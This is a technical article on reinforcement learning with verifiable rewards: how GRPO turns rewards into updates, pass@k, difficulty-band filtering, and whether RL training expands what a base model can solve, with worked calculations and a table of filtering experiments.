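# Difficulty-based data filtering and whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning abilities

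## How reinforcement learning uses problem difficulty, and what "new ability" can mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes the solutions that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a script can easily check an answer by comparing a number with the known result or running code against tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use RLVR successfully. Most of the industry adopted the method soon afterward.

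An RLVR run starts from a base model, which here means the model just before that run, whatever training it has already had. A common practice is to train on problems the base model solves some of the time, often in 20% to 80% of attempts, and to drop the ones it always or never solves. This practice fits the view that RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Researchers disagree about whether that view is right, and some of the disagreement is over what would count as a new ability.

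### One training step

One of Lambert's example problems is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. Suppose a training run samples eight rollouts from a weak model on this problem. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the reasoning. The attempts differ because the model writes one token (a word fragment) at a time and chooses each partly by chance. One attempt counts 1 as a prime and arrives at 78, and another leaves out 19 and arrives at 58. The checker looks only at the final number, not the reasoning, and gives a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else.

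The algorithm then has to turn these rewards into a push on each rollout. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does so by comparing the rollouts on a problem with one another. Each rollout receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update changes the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

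With only one correct rollout in eight, the advantages become +2.65 for the correct rollout and −0.38 for each incorrect one, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. Some researchers regard this as a bias and leave out the division by the standard deviation. Lambert points out that this change gives less weight to problems where only a few attempts succeed, which can provide some of the most valuable signal.

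GRPO also limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. According to *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, with the usual limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before training stops raising it. At that rate, the token needs more than twenty rounds to reach 0.5. The limit has no effect on raising a token already at 0.9, because a 20% increase would take it above 1.

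Now suppose none of the eight attempts is correct. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator, as in the formula that *F-GRPO* (2026) gives, so all eight advantages are 0. The same happens when all eight are correct. Such a zero-advantage group gives the algorithm no reward signal. Some runs add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, which still applies but holds no information about the problem. The eight failures may differ in quality. One attempt might make a mistake only in the last addition while another is nonsense, but GRPO can't distinguish them because it uses only differences in reward and both scored 0.

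### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate p of a problem is the probability that one rollout is correct. It depends on the model and the sampling method as well as the problem, so it changes as the model trains. The probability that all eight rollouts in a group are wrong is (1 − p)^8, which is 17% at a pass rate of 0.2, 66% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.01. A problem can therefore produce a zero-advantage group even though the model sometimes solves it.

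To test whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers sample many rollouts and count the problem as solved if at least one succeeds. Pass@k is the share of problems solved this way in k rollouts. For a single problem with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability of at least one success. A model with a pass rate of 0.01 on a problem will probably fail in a handful of attempts, but its pass@256 is about 0.92. With a pass rate of 0.0001, pass@256 is about 0.025.

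Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the measure to Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Three of their example problems had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in their test with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

They also worked out how to estimate pass@k from a finite sample. Draw n rollouts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is

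1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k rollouts that contain no correct one. With eight rollouts, two of them correct, and k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible selections miss both successes, and the estimate is 0.79. The tempting shortcut of putting the observed pass rate of 0.25 into 1 − (1 − p)^4 gives 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

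Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. If only the final answer is checked, a large k also gives a model many chances to guess it correctly. For that reason, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked some of the successful solutions by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

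### Filtering before and during training

Offline filtering takes place before the run. The developers sample each candidate problem from the starting model, perhaps 16 times, and keep those with a measured pass rate inside a difficulty band. With 16 rollouts, the 20–80% band means 4 to 12 correct. Other developers remove far fewer problems. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a filter that kept every problem with 1 to 15 correct out of 16. For questions that needed web searches, where rollouts take more resources, the same developers had a different model answer each question 32 times and dropped those it got right too often. A "pass rate" in a training recipe may therefore come from a different model than the one being trained.

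Measured pass rates are also noisy. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.25 belongs inside the 20–80% band, but about 40% of the time it yields three or fewer successes in 16 rollouts, and the filter discards it. More rollouts reduce this noise but don't eliminate it. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used 32 rollouts, a difficulty filter flagged 218 prompts under all five random seeds and 404 under at least one. Most of the 218 had no successes and would have given GRPO no training signal, but removing all 404 would have eliminated more than a quarter of the usable signal.

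Online filtering uses the current model's pass rates during the run. DAPO's dynamic sampling draws more problems than it needs, discards those for which the model's answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing until the batch is full. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests narrower pass-rate bands, such as 20–80%, and refills the batch in the same way. The main difference from offline filtering is that a rejected problem can return. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps problems that are too hard early on in the pool and trains on them once some rollouts succeed, but permanently removes problems with a measured pass rate above 0.8. Some teams combine the two methods, filtering once at the start and again later with checkpoints saved during training.

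DAPO's filter drops groups of rollouts that are all right or all wrong. Their advantages are zero, so dropping them loses no reward signal from those rollouts. A 20–80% band also drops groups with one, two or three successes in 16, which have non-zero advantages, so dropping those groups needs further justification.

### Two claims behind the band

One such argument is that models learn the most per unit of compute from problems of medium difficulty. Bae and colleagues support this with a bound that depends on the variance of the reward, which is greatest at a pass rate of 0.5. Arithmetic alone supports part of the argument, since with eight rollouts, a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 produces a usable group 99% of the time, compared with 8% for a problem with a pass rate of 0.01.

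The other argument is that reinforcement learning can improve only what the model already does sometimes. Yue and colleagues hold a strong form of this view. They compare pass@k before and after training and conclude that the reasoning abilities of RLVR models "originate from and are bounded by the base model."

The zero-advantage calculation proves only that an all-wrong group contributes nothing to the current update, so it does not prove the ceiling. For the earlier problem with a pass rate of 0.01, eight rollouts will nearly always contain no success, but 256 rollouts will contain at least one 92% of the time, using 32 times the compute. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises fixed group sizes for this reason and gives harder problems more rollouts. Filtering out such a problem saves compute, but it does not show that the model could not have learned from it.

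Training on one problem can also improve the model on others, because all of them update the same parameters. Lambert notes that gains on training questions carry over to questions the model has never seen. A problem with a pass rate near zero initially provides no signal of its own, but training on related problems may raise its pass rate until the model sometimes solves it, and an online filter will then include it. If this happens enough times in succession, the model could solve problems that the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts. Each update would still have drawn on successes the model was already producing at that point.

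The ceiling claim is close to a truism if "sometimes does already" refers to the current model and the method learns only from rewards on its own rollouts. If the phrase refers to the base model, experiments could refute the ceiling claim, and the efficiency claim can be true either way. The ceiling could also be real even if the most efficient training problems are far from medium difficulty. ReNCE, for example, trained better when it kept only problems with at least half their rollouts wrong. A developer's choice of a 20–80% band is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can achieve.

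### Four meanings of "new ability"

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides researchers into those who think RLVR brings out capabilities already latent after pretraining and those who think it creates new ones. "New" can refer to at least four different results, each of which has to be measured differently. In the table, k is a number of rollouts fixed in advance and kept the same before and after training.

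| Meaning | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Greater reliability (sharpening) | Some correct rollouts within k | Many more correct rollouts; pass@1 rises and pass@k at large k changes little |
| Solving what was unsolved at a fixed budget (expansion) | No correct rollout within k | Correct rollouts within the same k |
| A new combination of old skills (composition) | Reliable on each component alone; no full solution within k | Full solutions within k, including for combinations absent from the training problems |
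| A skill whose components were absent | Failure on at least one component, even with that step isolated and spelled out | Success on that component, with no demonstrations of it during training |

Single-attempt accuracy cannot be used to distinguish sharpening from expansion. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of a score rising from 30% to 60%. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

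Sharpening can also produce large gains on a benchmark. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, analyse training that weighs reward against a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The ideal result multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 0.1 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer gains a factor of about 22,000 over a wrong one, which is enough to lift a pass rate of 0.001 to about 0.96. The base model could already produce every response that the trained model gives.

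Expansion is only meaningful relative to a stated sampling budget, the number of attempts a model gets at each problem. Zhai and colleagues formally define expansion as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve under unlimited sampling. But as Li and Liu point out, a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to nearly every sequence of tokens, so with unlimited attempts the base model could solve almost any problem. In practice, Zhai and colleagues used 64 attempts. The useful notion is effective support, meaning the solutions a model samples often enough to turn up within a given budget.

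The drawback is that the conclusion can change with the sampling budget. If training raises a pass rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, pass@256 rises from 0.025 to 0.92, which looks like expansion. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly have found a solution too, so the same change looks like sharpening. A small budget also leaves the pass rate uncertain. Zero successes in 64 rollouts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a pass rate as high as 4.6%.

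Composition and missing components concern how a newly solved problem became solvable. Pass@k alone cannot show this, so finding out requires testing the parts. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) did so with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 58213 into 82135, and G then turns that into 12135. Qu taught three small language models both operations separately. All three learned to perform each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that mixed the two, in 64 attempts at each.

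GRPO left two of these models at zero, although they had already learned the component skills. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to an average pass rate of 0.48 on the test problems. This counts as composition in the table, but according to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before the run, so GRPO had a few successes to build on. The result is expansion on the test problems at a budget of 64 attempts, but it probably began as sharpening of very rare successes on the training problems.

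Qu also trained versions of the models on F alone. These versions could not perform G, and GRPO did not improve them. This is expected if reinforcement learning cannot supply a missing component, but these models never produced a full solution for GRPO to reward either, so the runs cannot isolate that cause.

Another variant shows how hard it is to establish that a model lacks a skill. Qu gave the F-only models 300 worked examples of mixed problems. The models still failed almost every test of G by itself, but they used G correctly in some full solutions, and GRPO then raised their pass rates to between 0.17 and 0.40. Judged only by the isolated test, these models would have seemed to lack G.

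## Mathematical analysis of the learning signal and its limits

The efficiency argument for a difficulty band starts from the variance of the reward. A rollout on a problem with pass rate p earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the mean reward is p. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the model always or never solves the problem.

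GRPO also needs a mixed group, one that contains both correct and wrong rollouts. For a group of G rollouts, the probability of that is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With two rollouts this is exactly twice the variance. Larger groups help hard problems a great deal and medium ones hardly at all, as the table shows for groups of 8 and 64. (A problem with a pass rate of 0.9 has the same values as one with 0.1.)

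| Pass rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 | Weight without division, G = 8 | Weight with division, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

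The last two columns give a problem's total weight in an update, with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The weight is the sum of the absolute values of the advantages in a group, averaged over all the groups the model might produce, including those with no signal. Each weight is given as a fraction of the weight at p = 0.5.

### From variance to the update

Variance matters because it is a factor in the update itself. Suppose the algorithm subtracts the mean reward p and does nothing else. A correct rollout, which occurs with probability p, has an advantage of 1 − p. A wrong one, which occurs with probability 1 − p, has an advantage of −p. Each rollout also has a gradient, the parameter change that raises its log-probability fastest. Multiplying advantages by gradients and averaging gives

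expected update = p(1 − p) × (mean gradient of correct rollouts − mean gradient of wrong rollouts)

The variance therefore determines the size of the update only if the other factor, the difference between correct and wrong rollouts, is about the same for all problems. The algebra does not guarantee this, and the pass rate does not measure that difference. When the model guesses on a true-or-false question, the pass rate is 0.5 and the variance is as high as possible, but the correct and wrong rollouts may contain equally bad reasoning. By contrast, a single success on a hard problem may contain a step that none of the failures has.

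Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each group gets. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* that under GRPO the absolute advantages in a group of G rollouts add up to 2G√(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the share of correct rollouts. Without the division, the total would be 2Gp̂(1 − p̂). For a group of eight, the total with one success is 5.3 with the division and 1.75 without it, while the total for an even split is 8 and 4 respectively. The division therefore raises the weight of a group with one success from 44% to 66% of the weight of an evenly split group.

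The benefit for hard problems is much smaller when averaged over all groups. At a pass rate of 0.01, division raises the relative weight only from 0.04 to 0.06, because 92% of groups contain no success and have zero weight with or without division. The benefit grows with group size, and for very large groups division raises the relative weight at this pass rate from 0.04 towards 0.20.

In both versions the weight is symmetric around 0.5, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.25 counts as much as one with 0.75. The weight need not be symmetric. Yu and colleagues also consider dividing each advantage by √p̂, which makes a group's total proportional to √(1 − p̂). A problem solved in one of eight attempts then counts about a third more than one solved in four of eight.

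These numbers are a stronger argument for using a pass-rate band to choose which problems to sample than for using it to choose which groups to keep. An online filter computes the pass rate only after the model has written the rollouts, which is usually the step that takes the most compute. With a 20% cutoff, it then discards a group with one success in eight (12.5%), even though GRPO would have given that group two-thirds of the maximum weight. The remaining justification for discarding such groups is that updates also take compute, and a batch of fixed size has more total weight if it is filled with evenly split groups.

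### A bound that holds only as an approximation

Bae and colleagues support medium difficulty with a bound on the distance between the initial model and the best model that training could reach. As in Li and Liu's analysis, the best model under a penalty of strength β is obtained by multiplying the initial probability of every correct response by e^(1/β), then rescaling.

The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, draw responses from the initial model, take the logarithm of the ratio between each response's initial and ideal probability, and average. The rescaling constant is 1 − p + p·e^(1/β), since a share p of the initial probability grows by the factor e^(1/β) and the rest does not. For a correct response the log-ratio is the logarithm of this constant minus 1/β, and for a wrong one it is the logarithm alone. The average is therefore

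divergence = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

According to Proposition 3.1 in Bae and colleagues' paper, this divergence is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²) for any β above zero. The bound is greatest at a pass rate of 0.5, where the variance p(1 − p) is largest.

The inequality does not hold in general. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the exact divergence is 0.120, below the stated minimum of 0.125. The gap is small there but grows quickly as the penalty weakens.

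| β | Stated minimum at p = 0.5 | Exact divergence at p = 0.5 | Pass rate with the greatest exact divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 78.1 | 11.8 | 0.04 |

The inequality fails for every finite β at a pass rate of exactly 0.5, where the formula is supposed to be strongest. At that pass rate, the exact expression simplifies to log cosh(1/(2β)), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, and this is always less than the stated minimum of 1/(8β²). For β = 10, the difference is too small to appear in the table.

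The error comes from the proof, which assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1, expands the exponential in powers of 1/β, and drops the higher-order terms in the last line. The result is a good approximation when the penalty is strong relative to the reward. A more general result later in the same paper includes the missing terms. It writes the divergence as a series that starts with the variance divided by 2β², followed by a term for the skewness of the rewards and then further terms. For normally distributed rewards, only the variance term is nonzero, so the formula is exact. For rewards with several levels, Bae and colleagues keep an error term. For right-or-wrong rewards, the skewness term is positive below a pass rate of 0.5 and negative above it, which moves the peak toward harder problems.

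Setting the derivative of the exact divergence to zero gives the location of that peak:

p* = β − 1/(e^(1/β) − 1)

The pass rate that maximizes the divergence approaches 0.5 when β is very large and is almost equal to β when β is small. With β = 0.04, a problem with a pass rate of 0.001 has a divergence of 18.1, compared with 11.8 for a problem with a pass rate of 0.5. Some training runs omit the penalty, which is equivalent to setting β to zero, and the best pass rate by this measure goes to zero as β does. A developer who followed the exact formula would therefore fill the training set with problems the model almost never solves.

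Choosing the problems farthest from the optimum would be a poor plan for GRPO with small groups, because distance to the optimum does not measure signal per rollout. The divergence compares a starting point with an ideal endpoint and ignores how the algorithm gets from one to the other. A problem with a pass rate of 0.001 is far from the optimum, but a group of eight rollouts on it contains both correct and incorrect answers less than 1% of the time. The variance and mixed-group calculations therefore make a better case for medium difficulty, because they concern what the algorithm samples. Bae and colleagues' training results, which favour balanced bands, do not depend on the proposition either.

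At the ideal endpoint, the gain on a problem does not depend on the problem's difficulty if it is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) derives an exact identity for this gain. In the simplest case, the log-odds of success rise by 1/β on every problem. With β = 0.1, they rise by 10, which produces the jump in pass rate from 0.001 to 0.96 in the earlier example.

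Real training differs greatly from this ideal. Yang compares a base model with ProRL-1.5B, a released model trained from it with RLVR, on two competition problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. The trained model solved one problem 105 times and never solved the other. Chance in sampling does not explain the difference, because the results were nearly identical when Yang split the trained model's attempts into two halves (53 and 52 successes out of 64 on one problem, none in either half on the other).

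A possible reason is that, under Yang's general form of the identity, training can make likely responses more likely regardless of their reward. If most wrong attempts at a problem follow the same path to the same wrong answer, this effect reinforces that path much more than it would reinforce scattered errors. Two problems with equal pass rates can then have very different outcomes after training, and a filter based only on pass rate cannot distinguish them in advance.

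### Different objectives favour different difficulties

The variance argument takes for granted that the goal is to raise the average pass rate, or pass@1. Under that goal, an increase of one percentage point has the same value on any problem. Under pass@k it does not. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, differentiate 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p to find the value of a small increase:

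marginal value = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

The derivative of pass@k with respect to the pass rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 1 it is 1 everywhere. For k = 256 it is 256 at a pass rate of zero, 198 at 0.001, about 20 at 0.01 and 0.0005 at 0.05. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so making it more reliable barely increases pass@256.

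If one of eight training rollouts succeeds, the estimated pass rate is 1/8, and the corresponding pass@256 differs from 1 by about 10^−15. Chen, Zheng and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that only problems with no success in the group can still help expand the set of problems the model can solve in 256 attempts, and that most RLVR updates go to the other problems.

The inference relies too heavily on the estimate of 1/8. One success in eight is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a pass rate as low as 0.0064, where pass@256 is only 0.81. A large pool of very hard problems will also produce some successes by luck. At a pass rate of 0.001, one group in 125 contains a correct rollout, and an increase in the pass rate is worth nearly as much for those problems as for problems at zero. Discarding every problem with an observed success would lose these groups, in which GRPO gives the successful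 rollout its largest advantage.

A high marginal value is also of little use if the algorithm cannot produce the increase. The two considerations can be combined, at least roughly. Assume that the difference between correct and wrong gradients has the same size for every problem, and that the algorithm subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A small step then changes the pass rate by an amount proportional to the square of p(1 − p), since the variance enters once in the size of the step and once more in how the pass rate responds to it. Multiplying this by the marginal value gives the improvement in pass@k per step, which is greatest at

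p = 2/(k + 3)

For k = 1 the best pass rate is 0.5, which matches the usual argument. It falls to 0.18 for k = 8, 0.03 for k = 64 and about 0.008 for k = 256. It is below the common 20–80% band once k exceeds 7. It never reaches zero, because this algorithm gets no learning signal from a problem the model never solves, however valuable an improvement would be.

The assumption of equal gradient differences is crude, so the exact values are unreliable, though the direction of the effect is more reliable. There is good reason to train on medium problems to improve first-attempt accuracy, and reason to include much harder ones if the goal is to solve more problems within a few hundred attempts. At a pass rate of 0.008, about 94% of eight-rollout groups are all wrong, so the harder problems also require larger groups or an algorithm that can learn from failures. An all-wrong group provides some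 signal if the algorithm scores errors as −1 and does not subtract the group's mean. The update then makes the sampled errors less likely, but it has no correct solution to reinforce.

### The argument that training stays within the base model

The calculations so far concern speed. The ceiling claim, that RLVR cannot take a model beyond what its base model could already do, needs a separate argument. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states it formally. The paper defines a model's support on a problem as the set of correct responses to which the model gives a probability above zero. In on-policy training, the model learns only from responses it has just sampled. A response with probability zero is never sampled, so it never earns a reward and no update makes it more likely. Its probability therefore stays at zero throughout the run.

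Wu and colleagues conclude that the trained model's support lies inside the base model's. As a corollary, they state that the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as k grows without limit.

The paper acknowledges that the premise rarely holds, because the softmax function that turns a model's scores into token probabilities never gives an exact zero. Zeros arise only if the sampling settings create them, for instance by discarding the least likely tokens at each step. Without such a cutoff, either model would solve any problem given unlimited attempts, so the corollary compares two success probabilities that both equal 1.

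To make the argument relevant in practice, Wu and colleagues count a response as accessible only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.0001, rather than zero. Nearly every long solution falls below this threshold, even on easy problems. For example, if a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 10^−46. Learning depends on the combined probability of all correct solutions, which is the pass rate. A later version of the paper applies the threshold to that total instead.

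The original version also proves a limit on how much probability one training step can give to a response below the threshold, provided the model has not yet moved far from the base. With no deliberate exploration, the limit is

e^(1/β) × (τ + √(2δ))

where τ is the threshold and δ the KL divergence from the base model before the step. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that rare responses stay negligible under a strong penalty. The numbers do not bear that out. With β = 1, τ = 0.0001 and a divergence of only 0.01, the limit is 0.38, which would allow a response to go from one in ten thousand to more than one in three. With β = 0.1 the limit is far above 1 and excludes nothing.

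A direct calculation shows how much a penalty of this kind really restricts training. To raise a problem's pass rate from p to q, the model must move away from the base by a divergence of at least

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Raising the success probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes at least 3.9 units, while raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01, as in the earlier example of apparent expansion at 256 attempts, takes only 0.036. A penalty therefore strongly discourages turning a rare success into a reliable one, but does little to prevent a practically unsolved problem from becoming solvable within a few hundred attempts.

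Wu and colleagues also describe the ideal policy as the penalty goes to zero. It keeps the base model's correct responses in their original proportions and gives every other response a probability of zero. This policy contains no solution that the base model lacked, but in the later version of the paper they derive a result that is in tension with the ceiling claim. The ideal reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor of at least 1, so it cannot lower the pass rate or the expected pass@k at any k. If a trained model does worse than its base model at large k, the cause must be something this idealised account leaves out, such as the limited number of samples or the way a network's parameters affect many responses at once.

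The later version also corrects the original's theorem that any RLVR update reduces entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses. It gives a counterexample with two possible responses, a wrong one with probability 0.9 and a correct one with probability 0.1. A reward that makes them equally likely raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69.

### How many samples the base model needs

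If a problem's pass rate is above zero, direct training on it can begin only once a correct response appears among the rollouts of the whole run, which outnumber those in a single group. Chen, Zheng and colleagues went through the training set 20 times with eight rollouts per problem each time, for a total of 160 rollouts on each problem. A problem with a pass rate of 0.001 has a 15% chance of at least one success in 160 attempts, even if training on the other problems does not help. Out of a thousand such problems, about 150 would produce a correct rollout for GRPO to reinforce. At a pass rate of one in a billion, a thousand problems would produce 0.00016 successes on average, so for practical purposes direct training could not begin.

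Theorists call the relevant property of the base model coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to a target model, such as one that always answers correctly. The coverage profile at N is the probability that a response drawn from the target is at least N times as likely under the target as under the base model. A low value is good because it means the base model rarely gives the target's responses a much lower probability than the target does.

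If the target is the base model restricted to its own correct responses, each correct response becomes 1/p times as likely, where p is the base model's pass rate on the problem. The ratio is therefore at least N exactly when p is 1/N or less, and the coverage profile at 256 is the share of problems that the base model solves at most once per 256 attempts on average.

Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best. The shortfall from the target's performance is proportional to the coverage profile, up to constant factors. They do not claim this for reinforcement learning. They write that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary" for methods like GRPO and cite Yue and colleagues' measurements in support, so the theory cannot be used as independent confirmation of those measurements.

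Its main results concern where coverage comes from. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and developers usually track its progress by the average prediction error, which is a poor guide to coverage. The error summed over a whole response grows with its length, and the standard conversion from error to coverage implies that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage improves faster than the error suggests and does not deteriorate with length in this way. In their experiments with a graph-reasoning task, the model's overall divergence from the data kept falling during training, but its coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage was also the better predictor of pass@N at large N. The base model with the lowest prediction error is therefore not always the best starting point for RLVR.

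These theorems assume that the pretraining data already contain good responses to the task with reasonable frequency. If the data give a correct response 10% of the time, a model that covers the data well will also cover the task, but will need about ten times as many samples. If the data contain no good responses, the theorems give no guarantee. They explain why a base model can hold many rare but correct solutions, but not what training can do about a problem for which it holds almost none.

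Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, come closer to that question. They separate two costs of learning, the number of responses the algorithm has someone or something score and the number it samples from the model in total. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all problems and responses, between the ideal policy's probability and the base model's. They prove that in the worst case any algorithm in their framework must draw a number of samples on the order of

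min(coverage coefficient, e^(R/β))

where R is the maximum reward. For a single problem with right-or-wrong rewards and a weak penalty, the coefficient is close to 1/p. With a pass rate of 0.001 and β = 0.1, it is about 957.

By contrast, the number of scored responses required need not depend on coverage. An existing algorithm called XPO is designed to find informative responses, and the number of scores it needs depends on the complexity of the model and the accuracy required, however poor the base model is. But nobody knows how to run it in a reasonable amount of time. On this analysis, the bottleneck for a weak base model is the computation needed to search for good responses, rather than feedback about them.

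The result replaces the supposed hard limit with an amount of search that grows as the pass rate falls. That amount is modest for a pass rate of one in a thousand and infeasible for one in a trillion. However, Foster and colleagues prove the bound for a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, much like changing only the last layer of a network. The bound also describes the worst case, and structure in a set of problems may reduce the search needed. The same paper shows that, under further assumptions about that structure, an algorithm that explores step by step can rely on coverage of individual tokens instead of complete responses. This can reduce the search greatly, because a model may assign a fairly high probability to each step but an extremely low probability to the complete solution.

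### How learning on one problem changes another

A second gap in the support argument is its assumption that a response can become more likely only if the model samples it. This assumption holds for a table with a separate adjustable score for each response. Yu and colleagues derive the update for such a table and show that GRPO leaves the score of every unsampled response unchanged, because the advantages within a group sum to zero.

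A neural network has no such table, because all of its responses depend on the same parameters. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of an unsampled response is proportional to

the sum, over all sampled rollouts, of advantage × (gradient of the rollout · gradient of the unsampled response)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. If a correct rollout on an easy problem uses a technique that a harder problem also needs, reinforcing that rollout can make the model more likely to solve the harder problem, even if it has never solved it before.

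A toy example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the log-odds of solving problem A are w + a and those of solving problem B are w + b, where w is a shared parameter. A starts with a pass rate of 0.1 and B with 0.001. Training uses only A and raises w and a by equal amounts until A's pass rate reaches 0.9. A's log-odds rise by 4.4, and half of that comes from w, so B's log-odds rise by 2.2. This raises B's pass rate to 0.009 and its pass@256 from 0.23 to 0.90. The chance that a group of eight rollouts on B contains both successes and failures rises from 0.8% to 7%, which makes B much more useful for training.

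If B's log-odds depended on −w instead, the same training on A would lower B's pass rate to about 0.0001 and its pass@256 to about 0.03. Yu and colleagues note that these indirect changes contain no reward signal specific to the unsampled response. The checker has never scored that response, so the update raises or lowers its probability according to which rollouts it resembles, whether or not it is correct.

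## Training experiments that vary problem difficulty

Choosing training examples by difficulty predates RLVR. In 2009 Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston introduced the term curriculum learning for training that begins with easy examples and moves to harder ones. They trained one network to distinguish squares, circles and equilateral triangles before training it on rectangles, ellipses and irregular triangles. The designer of such a curriculum decides in advance which examples are easy. In self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed in 2010, the current model's errors determine which examples count as easy. Training starts with the examples the model already fits well and gradually adds the rest.

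Both methods delay hard examples but don't exclude easy ones. In 2018, Florensa, Held, Geng and Abbeel limited difficulty at both ends when they trained agents to reach goals, generating new goals that the agent reached sometimes but not always. An online difficulty band does much the same with mathematics problems. It is self-paced because whether a problem falls in the band depends on the model's current pass rate.

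### Bands compared under one algorithm

Bae and colleagues changed only the filter between runs. They first gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, brief supervised training on 1,100 worked solutions. Each GRPO step used 16 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The table shows single-attempt accuracy after GRPO, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 20.2 before GRPO.

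| Filter | Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 26.3 |
| One-sided, against hard problems | Above 0 | 24.9 |
| | Above 0.2 | 25.9 |
| | Above 0.4 | 23.8 |
| One-sided, against easy problems | Below 1 | 24.2 |
| | Below 0.8 | 24.8 |
| | Below 0.6 | 25.8 |
| Two-sided | Between 0 and 1 | 27.3 |
| | 0.1–0.9 | 28.4 |
| | 0.2–0.8 | 29.8 |
| | 0.3–0.7 | 30.1 |
| | 0.4–0.6 | 29.9 |

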